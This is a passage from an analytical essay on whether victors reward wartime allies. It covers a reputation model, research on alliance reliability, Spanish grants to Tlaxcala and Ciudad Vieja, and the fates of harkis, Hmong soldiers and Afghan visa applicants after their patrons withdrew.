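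European wars were therefore linked to the treatment of local elites, but the link contradicts the idea that a victor with rivals looks after its friends. It may conflict with the other cases less than it appears to. An Indian landowner could do little to help Britain beat France, but he could raise a revolt while British troops were busy elsewhere. War raised T, the danger he posed, and made any reward harder to afford, without making him much more useful. Makhno's cavalry could fight Wrangel, so the same kind of pressure made it more useful.

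The study measures the wealth of whole castes about two centuries later. Most of the people in it were not collaborators, and some had fought the British. The study is therefore better evidence of how an insecure conqueror treats powerful subjects in general than of how it treats its allies.

### When the ally gave cause

A defender of the victors could argue that the allies provoked some of these breaks, and that the end of a rivalry had little to do with them. The Left SRs murdered an ambassador and took up arms. Makhno would not put his army fully under Soviet control. Mir Jafar owed money, and British officials suspected him of plotting with the Dutch.

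One test of a victor's complaint against an ally is whether the victor tolerated the same conduct while it needed the ally. In October 1920, the Bolsheviks agreed in writing that Makhno's army could keep its own organization. By late November, they were treating its refusal to give up that organization as rebellion. Makhno's position had not changed, but Wrangel had been defeated in the meantime. The Company likewise tolerated Mir Jafar's arrears for three years and stopped tolerating them when Mir Qasim offered more. The complaint does not explain the timing in either case, even if it was justified.

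The objection does not apply to Britain's Native American allies or the Iraqi Kurds, who had done nothing to their patrons. It is strongest for the Left SRs, who left the government over policy and struck first, while they still held seats in the soviets and posts in the police. The Bolsheviks might have pushed them out later, as they did every other party, but the break came too early to know. This break is best coded as the ally's doing, although the Bolsheviks retaliated against many more people than those who had planned the killing.

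Allies also sometimes provoke the victor because they see that they are about to lose their protection. If so, the provocation is partly a result of the victor's growing security and is not a separate explanation. But this argument could explain away any counterexample, so it needs evidence that the ally was afraid before it acted. There is some evidence of this for Wu Sangui, who was facing the loss of his domain. The Left SRs' case does not provide it, since their public complaint was about Germany and the peasants, and they seem to have thought they could still win the argument.

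The SDF's share of the blame is harder to judge. Hürriyet Daily News' *Damascus, SDF agree to hold further talks on integration deal* reported that each side accused the other of obstructing the merger they had agreed in March 2025. In December, an unnamed SDF official said the government had offered to organize the SDF's troops into three divisions and several more brigades, under SDF commanders in the Kurdish areas. The two sides were still discussing terms when the fighting began. The January agreement provided for one division of three brigades and a separate brigade in Aleppo province.

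## Reputation, courts and written privileges

A victor may still reward an ally who has no army left, no service the victor needs and no rival to join, if breaking the promise would harm the victor elsewhere. Other potential partners might refuse to deal with a known cheat, or a court or higher authority might force the victor to keep the promise.

### When a good name is worth its price

Suppose a victor owes an ally a reward that costs *c*, due now. If it pays, other partners will go on dealing with it, and from the next period on their help is worth *b* each period. If it doesn't pay, they stay away for good. The victor counts a gain one period ahead as worth only a fraction *δ* of the same gain today, a gain two periods ahead as worth *δ²*, and so on. Its good name is therefore worth

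S = bδ + bδ² + bδ³ + …

Multiplying S by δ gives the same series without its first term, so S − δS = bδ, and S = bδ/(1−δ). The victor does better by paying as long as

**c ≤ bδ/(1−δ)**

The right-hand side is R from the earlier ledger, the loss from frightening off other partners. If this condition holds, keeping the promise is in the victor's own interest, even if the ally has no army and the victor feels no goodwill toward them.

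The same condition is δ ≥ c/(b+c). With c = 10 and b = 1, δ must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If a period is a year, the victor must value a gain next year at least about 91 percent as much as the same gain now.

Impatience lowers δ, and so does the risk of losing power, because a ruler who may be gone next year should count next year's gains for less. Suppose b = 1 and a secure ruler has a δ of 0.95. The largest reward worth giving is then 19. If an equally patient ruler has a one in ten chance of losing power each year, his δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, and the largest reward worth giving falls to about 5.9.

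If victory ends the need for partners, b is zero, so a good name is worth nothing and reputation cannot protect even a small reward, however patient the victor is. If the victor expects to need help for five more years, a δ of 0.95 makes its good name worth only about 4.3b. It may be worth less still if everyone knows which campaign will be the last. The partner in that campaign expects to be cheated and refuses to help, so the victor gains nothing by rewarding the partner before. That partner can work this out and refuses too, and so on back to the present. In practice, few conquerors know which campaign will be their last, and this uncertainty helps their allies.

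The calculation also assumes that every possible partner learns of a breach and reacts to it. Partners have to hear about the breach, believe that the victor was at fault, and take it as evidence of how the victor would treat them. If each has an independent 80 percent chance, all three happen about half the time. The victor then risks only about half of b, and δ has to reach 0.95 instead of 0.91.

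Victors can limit the damage that a betrayal does to their reputation. The accusations that the Bolsheviks published against Makhno would have made it harder for outsiders to tell who had broken the agreement. Even an obvious breach may not deter every future collaborator. Three years after the East India Company cheated Omichund, Mir Qasim was still willing to bargain with it for the throne of Bengal. He may have thought that the Company would treat a prince differently from a merchant who had threatened blackmail, or that the throne was worth the risk.

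### Do promise-breakers lose their partners?

Most research on this question concerns states and their military treaties, where a signed text makes a breach easier to identify. In *The Costs of Reneging*, Gibler (2008) found that a reputation for keeping or breaking alliances affected later alliances and disputes. Leaders who had violated an agreement were less likely to form new ones while still in office. In *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012) used data from 1816 to 2000 and found that states with a record of upholding agreements were significantly more likely to join later alliances.

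Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, doubted that the penalty for violating an alliance was large. They checked which of 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 later formed a new one. Seventeen of the 18 states that had violated an alliance did so, compared with 31 of the 42 that had not. Ecuador was the only violator left without an ally.

The figures do not show that cheating helps a state find allies, because demand for allies varied by region. Fourteen of the 18 violators were European states, and most of these joined NATO or the Warsaw Pact when the United States and the Soviet Union were looking for allies in Europe. Many of the reliable states were in Latin America, where demand was different. The test also measures only whether a state ever found another ally, not how long that took or on what terms. Gibler's result was about individual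 leaders, and Kimball and Alatassi accept that voters, rivals or foreign governments may hold leaders to account more than they do states. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that states that break their promises are shut out of later alliances.

Bad reputations may instead affect the terms that partners offer. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck, 2019) compares alliances to loans, where a lender who doubts a borrower can spread the risk. Using 71 violations between 1919 and 1989, it found that each past violation made a state about 4 percent more likely to enter its next alliance as one of several members rather than as a sole partner. In a group, one member's failure does less damage. Unreliable members also tended to be militarily stronger, so their partners may have accepted a greater risk of desertion because these members could give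 more help if they stayed.

States whose worst ally had one more violation on its record also held about 5 percent more two-party alliances. Narang and LeVeck read this as hedging, but warn that the pattern could arise without it, because a state with many allies is more likely to have one with a bad record.

A local ally can seldom protect itself like this. A town with an army outside its walls can't spread its risk over several conquerors, and a prince who needs foreign troops this month can't wait for a more honest patron. Conquerors may therefore lose less by cheating than states do by breaking treaties, because the people they deal with have fewer alternatives.

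Parties that expect to suffer for breaking a promise may also promise less. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found that alliances among democracies were more likely to require consultation in a crisis instead of committing the members to fight. They argue that democratic leaders foresee the consequences of breaking their word. This complicates comparisons of kept and broken promises, since the most reliable partners may look reliable partly because they promised little.

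Reputation can even give a victor a reason to withhold rewards. Barbara Walter, in *Reputation and Civil War* (2009), argued that governments facing many groups that might demand self-rule tend to refuse the first one to discourage the rest. *What American Credibility Myth?*, in War on the Rocks, reports that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges. Similarly, if a victor with a dozen armed allies rewards the one that threatens to revolt, the other eleven may start making threats. The victor could avoid this by rewarding them all on a fixed schedule before any of them complains, though that would take more resources.

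Other political scientists doubt that past conduct matters so much. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), studied crises before the First World War and argued that people attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. On his theory, a state that stands by its partners gets little credit, because they assume it had no choice, while a state that deserts them can get a bad reputation. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), found that leaders in the 1930s and the Cold War judged an opponent's threats by its present power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before.

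Mercer and Press mostly asked whether governments believe one another's threats, and War on the Rocks objects that this leaves out alliances, debt and other settings where researchers have found that reputation has an effect. But a possible collaborator could well reason like the leaders Press studied, ignoring the victor's record and considering only how much the victor will need it after the war. Christia's finding that a record of trustworthiness made little difference between warring groups also points this way. Overall, the evidence supports a modest effect of reputation among states that choose their partners freely, but there is little evidence that it extends to conquerors deciding whether to reward a defeated region's former rebels. Reputation alone is unlikely to explain a reward that lasted for centuries.

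### Tlaxcala

Tlaxcala, a highland state east of the Aztec capital, is probably the best-documented example of such a reward. The Aztecs and their allies had surrounded it and cut off its salt and cotton. Its warriors fought Cortés in September 1519, failed to destroy him and then joined him.

The Tlaxcalans' help mattered most the following summer, after the Aztecs had driven the Spanish out of the capital with heavy losses. Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed what was left of Cortés's force, but it sheltered the survivors and turned down an Aztec offer of alliance, which Xicotencatl the Younger, one of its commanders, had wanted to accept. Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged for desertion in 1521, and the Tlaxcalan army went on to help take the capital.

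#### Promises and grants

Nobody knows exactly what Cortés promised, because no treaty survives. Later in the century, Tlaxcalans claimed that he had offered them permanent freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control of neighbouring places such as Cholula. They had an interest in remembering the offer as generous. They never received Cholula, and if the other promises were as broad as they said, the Spanish kept them only in part.

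The royal grants are better documented. Charles Gibson traced them through Spanish and local records in *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952), which remains the standard history. In 1535 Charles I (the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V) promised that the Crown would never give the province to a private lord. He also granted the city a coat of arms and the title of loyal city. The promise mattered because the Crown was then granting most of central Mexico in encomiendas. Apart from a short period in the 1520s when Cortés seems to have held it, Tlaxcala had no encomendero. A council of Indigenous nobles ran its daily affairs under a Spanish official.

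Tlaxcala sent several embassies to Spain between the late 1520s and the 1580s, each asking the king to confirm earlier grants and add to them. Diego Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan governor, brought back the grant of 1535. Around 1552 the council had artists paint the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a large cloth that showed Tlaxcalan warriors fighting beside the Spanish in many battles. The historian Diego Muñoz Camargo went with the embassy of the 1580s and gave Philip II a long illustrated account of the province. In terms of the reputation condition, Tlaxcala was spending its own money to make sure that the king, who decided on its privileges, knew what it had done.

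#### What the Crown took anyway

Tlaxcala still had to pay the Crown 8,000 *fanegas* of maize a year (a fanega is somewhat more than a bushel). Officials described this as an acknowledgment of the king's authority, and it was light for so populous a province. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues describe Tlaxcala as only "relatively tax-exempt" in this period. Labour was a heavier burden. Tlaxcalans helped to build Puebla, which Spaniards founded nearby in 1531, and officials later sent them to work on Spanish wheat farms around Atlixco. Others fought in Spanish campaigns far from home.

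Other allies did worse than Tlaxcala. Huejotzingo, just to the west, had also supported Cortés. In 1560 its council wrote to Philip II that, unlike Tlaxcala, it had never fought the Spanish, and complained of a steep rise in its tribute. Huejotzingo had spent some years under an encomendero and had no set of royal grants comparable to Tlaxcala's. It had probably also contributed less than Tlaxcala, which had sheltered the Spanish army after its defeat, and this may partly explain why it was treated worse.

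West of the Aztec domains, the Purépecha ruler Tangaxuan II submitted to the Spanish without a war. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues say the Spanish rewarded his people with considerable autonomy for a time. But in 1530 Nuño de Guzmán, who headed the royal government in Mexico City, had him tortured and killed. The Crown eventually recalled Guzmán and detained him in Spain, too late to help Tangaxuan. His death shows why an ally with enemies nearby and a protector across the ocean may prefer soldiers to written privileges.

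#### The colonists of 1591

In 1591 Viceroy Luis de Velasco asked Tlaxcala for 400 families to settle on the northern frontier. The Spanish had spent four decades fighting the nomadic peoples there, whom they called Chichimecs, and were trying to make peace by giving them food and clothing and settling farmers among them. The Spanish needed settlers who could farm and build towns and whom they could trust with weapons.

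Tlaxcala negotiated terms before any colonists left. The colonists and their descendants would be free of tribute and forced labour forever and rank as minor nobles. They could carry arms and ride saddled horses, and their settlements would have their own land, separate from that of the Spaniards and Chichimecs. More than 900 people set out that summer and settled near San Luis Potosí, Saltillo and other northern towns. San Esteban, the colony beside Saltillo, kept its own government until after Mexico became independent.

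The viceroy's request is evidence that the Crown still needed Tlaxcala seventy years after the conquest, so b was well above zero. The Tlaxcalans knew well how the Crown treated its allies. They agreed to send people north, but only after getting a long list of terms in writing, so they must have trusted the Crown's word to some extent but not completely.

#### Erosion

In Tlaxcala, the privileges lost much of their value over the sixteenth century. Epidemics killed a large part of the population in the 1540s and again in the 1570s. The Crown forbade Spaniards to take land there, but viceroys granted them ranches anyway, and Tlaxcalan nobles sold them more land. By 1600 Spanish estates occupied much of the province. Late in the century the Crown introduced new taxes on its Indigenous subjects and tried to collect them in Tlaxcala.

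Good relations with the Spanish could not protect an ally from disease. Texcoco had broken with the Aztecs and let Cortés use its lakeshore to attack the capital. Its population fell from 64,589 in 1548 to 12,658 in 1570 and 3,851 in 1790, by the count that Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues use.

They also found that settlements in lordships independent of the Aztecs, which had been freer to join the Spanish, tended to be about twice as large in 1790 as similar settlements elsewhere. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for geography and climate. These lordships also contained about two-thirds of the settlements in the sample, far too many to represent only Spain's allies. The result is therefore weak evidence that helping the Spanish made a town larger in the long run.

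Tlaxcala's political status lasted longer than its wealth. In the 1780s the Crown reorganized Mexico and placed the province under the governor of Puebla. Tlaxcalans protested, citing their old grants, and in 1793 the Crown separated the province from Puebla again. Tlaxcala is still a separate state, one of the smallest in Mexico.

Compared with its neighbours, Tlaxcala counts as rewarded within the lifetimes of those who made the bargain, although the Spanish probably kept only some of their promises. In the 1790s it still had better legal standing than most, but it was hardly better off in land or labour, and an Indigenous farmer working on a Spanish estate there may not have noticed much difference.

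### The petition of Ciudad Vieja

Other Indigenous allies besides the Tlaxcalans also claimed rewards as conquistadors. In 1563, for instance, the nobles of Xochimilco, south of Mexico City, reminded Philip II of their loyalty in the siege of the capital and in later campaigns. *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), edited by Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk, collects studies of such allies.

The fullest record comes from Guatemala. According to *Memories of Conquest* (Matthew 2012), thousands of allies from central Mexico and Oaxaca invaded Central America alongside a few hundred Spaniards between 1524 and 1528. Hundreds stayed as colonists, many of them in Ciudad Vieja, near the Spanish capital of Santiago. *Por ser valientes* (Matthew 2015) follows the case their leaders brought to free themselves from tribute. The 423-folio file covers more than a decade.

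Ciudad Vieja's leaders started with documents in their favour. The Crown had exempted Indigenous conquistadors from encomiendas and forced labour in 1532 and again in 1543. In January 1564 Francisco de Oñate and Juan de Tapia presented a formal proof of service, using the same kind of questionnaire that Spanish conquistadors used. Oñate, a Tlaxcalan noble, had earlier complained that he lost his inheritance at home while serving Spanish interests in Guatemala. Twenty-two Spaniards and seven Nahuas (speakers of the main language of central Mexico) testified for the petitioners. Several of the Spaniards had fought in the original campaigns.

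The governor sent the file to Spain in 1565 and ordered the petitioners to pay tribute like everyone else until the Council of the Indies, which advised the king on American affairs, had decided. They sent a delegation to Mexico City to protest. In February 1571 the Council ruled against them.

#### Changing the argument

They appealed, and in 1573 they submitted a new proof. The earlier one had mostly described what the allies did in the war, while the new one focused on who they were. Four Spaniards and four elderly Nahuas answered questions about whether the allies had been nobles and warriors, whether they had paid tribute before the Spanish came, whether Castilian law exempted nobles and conquerors from such payments, and whether they had married in church. The petition listed 209 conquistadors or their children by name.

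The petitioners also dropped some of their comrades. By the end of 1564, their case had grown to include some Maya groups that had fought on the Spanish side, but in 1573 it covered only people from Mexico and Oaxaca. One witness, from Cholula, described the conquerors as more capable than the other Indians of the country. Matthew does not say for certain why the petitioners narrowed their case. A likely reason is that a tribute exemption costs the Crown more with each group that shares it. Local Maya allies were also harder to distinguish from the people the Crown meant to tax. Allies may therefore have to compete with one another for privileges even after the war.

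From 1622, Ciudad Vieja no longer had to pay some of the tribute that its Maya neighbours owed. This relief came 58 years after the original petition, when probably none of the men who had marched from Mexico in the 1520s were still alive. Matthew detects a sense of betrayal in the testimony of 1573. But the town kept its identity and privileges throughout the colonial period, and its leaders were still petitioning in 1799, this time against having to work in a hospital. Under the two-date coding, the Crown largely failed the conquerors themselves but gave their descendants a better status than comparable neighbours had.

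No one seems to have counted how many such petitions succeeded across Spanish America, and any count would have to allow for the fact that some kinds of petition probably survive better than others. In these cases, the Crown seems to have granted honours such as coats of arms and titles more readily than it gave up revenue, as the reputation condition would predict when c is small.

### Why the Crown listened

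The Spanish Crown was far away and had its own soldiers, so it did not have to hear any of these cases. But it had several reasons to hear them that had little to do with gratitude.

The Crown worried about its own settlers. An encomendero who controlled thousands of workers could become a lord in his own right, as the rebellion in Peru in the 1540s showed. Denying him a town weakened him and kept the town's tribute for the king. The Crown also learned from petitions what its people were doing, because Indigenous leaders had every reason to report abuses that officials in Mexico wanted to hide. The popes had granted Spain its American claims on the understanding that it would convert the inhabitants, so a king who ignored the inhabitants' complaints weakened his own claim.

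By the 1590s the government in Mexico City had a special court for Indigenous people, with salaried lawyers, funded by a small annual levy on Indigenous households. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues cite work by Edgar Franco Vivanco, who showed that Indigenous communities used both Spanish courts and rebellion to defend their rights and limit what colonists took from them.

Such a court can make a promise believable when neither party can do so alone. Suppose a settler could gain 10 by forcing an allied town to work for him, and the Crown would fine him 20 if it found out and acted. With a 30 percent chance of being fined, he expects to lose 6 and goes ahead. If embassies and lawyers raise the chance to 60 percent, he expects to lose 12 and leaves the town alone. The ally has made a breach more costly for the settler without becoming any stronger.

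The outcome then depends on whether the third party wants to act. Britain did not want to act on the restoration clause in the Treaty of Ghent. The Spanish Crown had a lasting interest in restraining settlers, but not in restraining itself. If that interest explains its conduct, its allies should have fared better against settlers' demands than against the Crown's own.

| Claim | Who would gain if it failed | What happened |
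|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala to stay out of private hands | Settlers | It did, to the end of colonial rule |
| Spaniards to stay off Tlaxcalan land | Settlers | The Crown forbade them to take it, but they moved in anyway |
| Tlaxcala to pay no tribute | The Crown | It paid maize every year and faced new taxes later |
| Ciudad Vieja to stay out of encomiendas | Settlers | The Crown agreed in 1532 and again in 1543 |
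| Ciudad Vieja to pay no tribute | The Crown | The Council refused in 1571, and partial relief came in 1622 |

The pattern roughly fits, since the Crown was quick to grant protection from encomenderos and slow to give up its own income. The main exception is Tlaxcalan land, where the Crown seems to have had a motive to act but too little control over its viceroys and settlers. Five claims from two communities are too few to prove much, and the Crown may also have found it simpler to forbid an encomienda than to go without tribute it needed for its wars in Europe.

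A competing explanation is that Spain rewarded allies because it still needed them. It went on fighting in the Americas for generations and kept recruiting Indigenous allies, so it had reason to treat the old ones well. In *Indian Conquistadors*, Bret Blosser connects the political leverage of Indigenous archers on Mexico's north-western frontier to their military service. Military need could explain the terms of 1591. It explains less well why the Crown restored Tlaxcala's separate status in 1793, when it no longer needed Tlaxcalan warriors. By then the Crown also gave up little by granting the request.

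The written grants probably helped because they outlasted everyone involved. A new viceroy who had never heard of the retreat of 1520 could read what an earlier king had signed, so Tlaxcalans did not have to persuade him of their grandparents' bravery. But documents worked only while someone with power over the officials was willing to read them. India's constitution protected the princes' privy purses on the same basis, until Parliament amended it. In both countries, the promise was safer against people who answered to someone else than against those who could rewrite the rules.

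## When the patron withdrew

A conqueror can reward its allies with what it has won, such as land, offices or a share of the taxes. A patron that has lost a war, or has decided to leave one, no longer has these to give. Its allies need a way out of the country and somewhere to live, usually on the patron's own territory. The patron can abandon them by doing nothing, which leaves them under the rule of the people they fought. This difference may be large enough to justify excluding withdrawals from a count of conquests.

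In the ledger, most of the reasons to pay disappear with the last troops. The ally has no more fighting to do, so U falls to nothing, unless the patron can use its soldiers elsewhere, as Britain used the Gurkhas. The ally can do little harm to a patron that has gone home, so F and T also fall close to zero. The condition for paying shrinks to

**R + H ≥ C**

R is still the loss from frightening off other partners, and H is still the value the patron places on its word or on the ally. C is now the burden of evacuation and resettlement, which can go far beyond the price of the flights. A rescue may anger the new rulers, with whom the patron has often just made peace, and voters at home may not want the refugees.

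A late reward is also worth less after a withdrawal than after a conquest, because allies left behind may die before they receive it. Suppose that one in ten of them dies each year from reprisals, prison or the dangers of escape. After five years, 59 percent are still alive. If the patron waits twenty years and then honours every surviving claim, it rewards only 12 percent of the allies it left behind.

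### The harkis

During the Algerian war of independence (1954–62), the French army recruited Algerian Muslims to fight the National Liberation Front (FLN). Most people now call these auxiliaries *harkis*, after the harkas, the units in which many served. The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Tamazount et autres c. France* (2024), a judgment on claims by harkis' children, describes much of what happened to the harkis. By an army inspector's count, 153,000 auxiliaries were serving in March 1962, about 60,000 of them in harkas. Some had joined for the pay, and others because the FLN had killed their relatives or the army had pressed them. Officers had told many of them that France would stay.

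On 18 March 1962, France and the provisional Algerian government signed the Évian accords, which brought a ceasefire and led to independence in July. They included safety guarantees meant to cover the harkis, so France was relying on its former enemy to protect its own auxiliaries. A decree of 20 March let harkis join the regular army, go home with a discharge payment, or take a six-month civilian contract while they decided. The army took back its weapons, and most of the men returned to their villages.

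The French government at first seemed willing to evacuate those in danger. On 10 April, a committee of officials from several ministries recommended moving threatened auxiliaries to France, and the next day ministers asked for lists of names. Some French officers had already begun to arrange passage for their own men. But on 12 May, Louis Joxe, the minister for Algerian affairs, telegraphed that auxiliaries who landed in France outside the official plan would in principle be sent back. The armed forces minister confirmed the order the same day. The official plan moved slowly, and the convoys stopped from 19 July to 19 September, just after independence, when the FLN had begun mass reprisals.

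French troops were still in Algeria on 24 August 1962, when their headquarters told officers never to search the villages for harkis, the Algerians who had fought for France. President Charles de Gaulle thought the risk of restarting the war was too high. A legal adviser to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, later cited domestic motives too. The government lacked the means to house the families, and it feared that members of the OAS, a terrorist group fighting to keep Algeria French, would slip in among them. Transport was probably a small part of the difficulty of rescuing the harkis.

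#### The death toll

The harkis' killers included FLN fighters and men who had joined only after the March ceasefire and wanted to make up for their earlier inactivity. Nobody knows how many harkis died. That November, the journalist Jean Lacouture reported in *Le Monde* that more than 10,000 had died. A French report of 1963 put the number of auxiliaries tortured and killed at 25,000. A 2007 study by the Economic and Social Council, an official advisory body, called that figure far too low. Harki associations often use 150,000, the highest of the common figures.

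An official reached the nationwide estimate of 150,000 deaths by extrapolating from a report on one district, Akbou. The district's sub-prefect had described 750 arrests from July 1962 and written that the FLN had executed half of the prisoners, about a third of them civilians. Akbou may have been more violent than other places, and 150,000 is nearly the number of auxiliaries in service in March 1962, although it could include relatives and men who had served earlier. In 2018, an official working group that included members of harki associations wrote that historians were gradually settling on 60,000 to 80,000. Some historians still prefer much lower numbers, but even 25,000 deaths would equal about a sixth of the number of auxiliaries serving at the ceasefire.

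#### The camps and the courts

Perhaps 90,000 harkis and family members reached France in the 1960s. The government sent many of them to camps in the south, such as Rivesaltes and Bias. Food and medical care were poor, and the authorities imposed curfews, opened residents' mail and used their welfare payments to run the camps. Some families stayed at Bias until 1975, when harkis' children protested and took hostages, pushing the government to close the remaining camps.

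Parliament passed laws recognizing the harkis' service in 1974, 1994 and 2005. Presidents acknowledged their treatment in speeches from 2001 onwards, and in 2016 François Hollande accepted that French governments were responsible for abandoning them. In February 2022, when a harki who had been 25 at independence would have been 85, a law set up a commission and lump-sum compensation for people who had lived in the camps.

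Abdelkader Tamazount, the son of a harki, was born in the Rivesaltes camp in 1963 and lived in the Bias camp until 1975. He asked the government for compensation in 2011, and in 2018 the Conseil d'État awarded him €15,000, or €1,250 for each year in the camps. The European Court of Human Rights found that conditions at Bias had violated human dignity and that such awards were too small, according to its summary, *Judgment concerning France* (2024). The court could examine only the period after May 1974, when France joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

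Neither the Conseil d'État nor the European Court of Human Rights held France at fault for leaving the harkis in Algeria. The Conseil d'État treated the failure to protect or evacuate them as part of France's relations with Algeria, which French courts do not review for fault. The European Court accepted this, partly because claimants could still bring claims that did not require proof of fault. A harki's child could therefore win damages for growing up in a camp, but the courts largely could not review the decision that led to the deaths of thousands of men.

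### The Hmong army in Laos

In 1961, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began arming the Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands, against Laotian communists and their North Vietnamese allies. A 1962 international agreement barred foreign troops from Laos, which made a local army especially useful to the United States. According to the History News Network's *It's been 40 years since the Hmong fled Laos after the CIA's failed secret war*, the CIA recruited General Vang Pao and tens of thousands of Hmong men and boys. As fighting left fields untended, many villages came to depend on rice that American aircraft dropped.

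Many Hmong veterans later said that American officers had promised to look after them if the war went badly. No written agreement has come to light, and historians disagree about what the officers said and whether they had the authority to say it. Such a promise is hard to enforce or to prove broken, and officials who had never heard of it made many of the decisions that followed.

About 18,000 Hmong soldiers remained in Laos after the ceasefire of February 1973. In May 1975, as the communists took over, American officers flew Vang Pao, other senior officers and their families from the base at Long Tieng to Thailand. The flights carried about 2,500 people, or about one for every seven soldiers in the 1973 force. Thousands more people waited at the airstrip for aircraft that did not come.

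Tens of thousands of Hmong then made their own way to Thailand, many crossing the Mekong on rafts or by swimming, while others fought on in the mountains. The Thai government kept the refugees in camps, some for more than a decade. The 1975 American law that funded refugee resettlement covered Vietnamese and Cambodians, and Congress added Laotians only in 1976. CIA officers and aid workers who knew the Hmong argued for admitting them. By the 1990 census, more than 90,000 Hmong lived in the United States, many of them children born there. The last large group, about 15,000 people who had been living around a Thai temple, began to arrive in 2004.

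Official recognition of the army took longer, because the American government had kept the war secret. The army got a memorial at Arlington National Cemetery in 1997. In 2000, Congress let up to 45,000 veterans and their spouses or widows become citizens without passing the English test. After 2001, new anti-terrorism rules made it harder for some Hmong to get asylum or permanent residence, because they had fought the Laotian government. Congress removed this obstacle in 2007. A 2018 law allowed some veterans to be buried in national cemeteries, but they still did not get the pensions or health care that American veterans receive.

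### Afghans who worked for the United States

Since 2009, US law has allowed Afghans who gave the American government "faithful and valuable service" to apply for a Special Immigrant Visa. The service must now have lasted at least a year, and applicants first need *Chief of Mission approval*, an official decision that their service qualifies. The law limits how many visas the government can issue to principal applicants, but their spouses and children do not count towards the limit.

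American forces left in August 2021, and most of these allies did not get onto the evacuation flights. But the United States rewarded many of them after the withdrawal, when they were of no further military use to it. The State Department's *An Update to the Status of the Afghan Special Immigrant Visa Program* (2026) counts about 160,000 visas issued between 2009 and January 2026, including those for family members, and more than half of them were issued after the withdrawal. The Dispatch's *The Enduring Betrayal of America's Afghan Allies* (2025) put the number of Afghans resettled by all routes in the four years after the fall of Kabul at 195,000.

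In January 2025, the US government suspended the flights that took Special Immigrant Visa applicants out of Afghanistan. A travel ban that June exempted Afghans with these visas. In November, after an Afghan national attacked two National Guard members in Washington, killing one, the government paused decisions on whether applicants' service qualified. From 1 January 2026, the travel ban also covered these visas. The State Department's *Posting of the Afghan Special Immigrant Visa (SIV) Quarterly Report* (2026) shows where the program stood three months later.

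| Position on 31 March 2026 | Principal applicants | Family members |
|---|---|---|
| Application incomplete | 62,043 | Not given |
| Waiting for Chief of Mission approval | 66,126 | Not given |
| Waiting for an interview date | 15,522 | 63,374 |
| In further checks after an interview | about 318 | 221 |
| Received a visa, January to March | 1 | 2 |

The government had issued 2,036 visas in the previous quarter. It still interviewed 1,849 people between January and March, but the head of AfghanEvac, an advocacy group, told KPBS that consular officers were refusing everyone because of the ban (*Hundreds of thousands of Afghans shut out of US resettlement*, 2026). Only 5,978 visas remained for principal applicants, enough for fewer than two in five of those waiting for an interview even if the ban ended.

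AfghanEvac's *The Afghan SIV Program* (2026) reports that 178,110 people, including families, had approval but no visa in August 2025, more than twice the number the State Department lists as waiting for interviews. The difference may partly be people who have approval but have not yet sent in the documents needed for an interview. Adding up the stages in the table would overstate how many people are owed visas, since some applicants never did qualifying work.

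The approval rate is also hard to interpret. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Enduring Sentinel and Other U.S. Government Activities Related to Afghanistan* (2026) reports that the State Department approved 429 applicants and denied 2,362 between April and early June 2026. Some of those denied had false papers or too little service. Others may have served but been unable to prove it, because many contractors closed after 2021 and destroyed the necessary records. The department expects to decide the last of these cases by the end of spring 2032, nearly eleven years after the withdrawal.

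The reprisals in Afghanistan seem to have been much smaller than those against the harkis. The Taliban government announced an amnesty in 2021, though killings continue. The United Nations mission recorded the deaths of five former members of the Afghan security forces in the first three months of 2026. Such counts can miss cases and do not show how many people are safe only because they are in hiding.

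Some Afghans got as far as Qatar. In June 2026, 1,051 people were living at Camp As Sayliyah, a former American base, and the United States was offering $4,575 to each main applicant who would go back to Afghanistan. The camp held visa applicants, refugees and relatives of people already in America. The government had planned to close it by the end of September but agreed to keep it open for nine more months, as Tubman reported in *Afghan allies get 9-month reprieve* (2026).

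Even allies who had already reached America became less secure, because their reward was permission to live there, which the government could take back. Hundreds with permanent residence received letters warning that the government had revoked or denied the basis for their visas, according to NPR's *They fought for the U.S. in Afghanistan* (2026). The previous administration sent the first letters as part of a search for fraud.

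### Who pressed for payment

People who had served with these allies were usually the first to push for helping them. French officers brought some harkis to France against orders, CIA officers lobbied for the Hmong, and American veterans organized private efforts to get Afghans out of Kabul. They knew the allies by name and could vouch for them. But officers could rescue only a limited number of people without their government's help, and in May 1962 the French government made officers who tried subject to discipline.

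Resettled allies and their children later did much to secure further benefits. Harkis' children brought the court cases, and their generation staged the protests of 1975. Bruce Vento, who sponsored the American citizenship law of 2000, represented a part of Minnesota where many Hmong had settled. An ally who reaches the patron's country can eventually vote, sue or speak to a newspaper there. People still in Laos or Algeria had few ways to do any of this, so the later benefits went mainly to those who had already escaped, which was the most important benefit.

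| Allies | Who pressed | How long it took | Who lived to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harkis | A few officers, then harki associations and harkis' children | 12 years to the first recognition law, 60 to compensation for the camps | Some of those who reached France, and by 2022 mainly their children |
| Hmong | CIA officers and aid workers, then Hmong Americans | About a year to resettlement funding, 25 to easier citizenship, 43 to burial rights | Mostly people who had survived the escape to Thailand |
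| Afghans | American veterans, advocates, members of Congress and lawyers | The visa law came 12 years before withdrawal, but tens of thousands still wait | More than 80,000 people with visas issued since September 2021, including families |

Nobody has a reliable count of how many harkis or Hmong soldiers died before their patron did anything for them. The table also lists benefits of very different value, such as a visa issued in 2022 that may have saved an Afghan interpreter's life and a burial plot that could not help a Hmong soldier killed in 1976.

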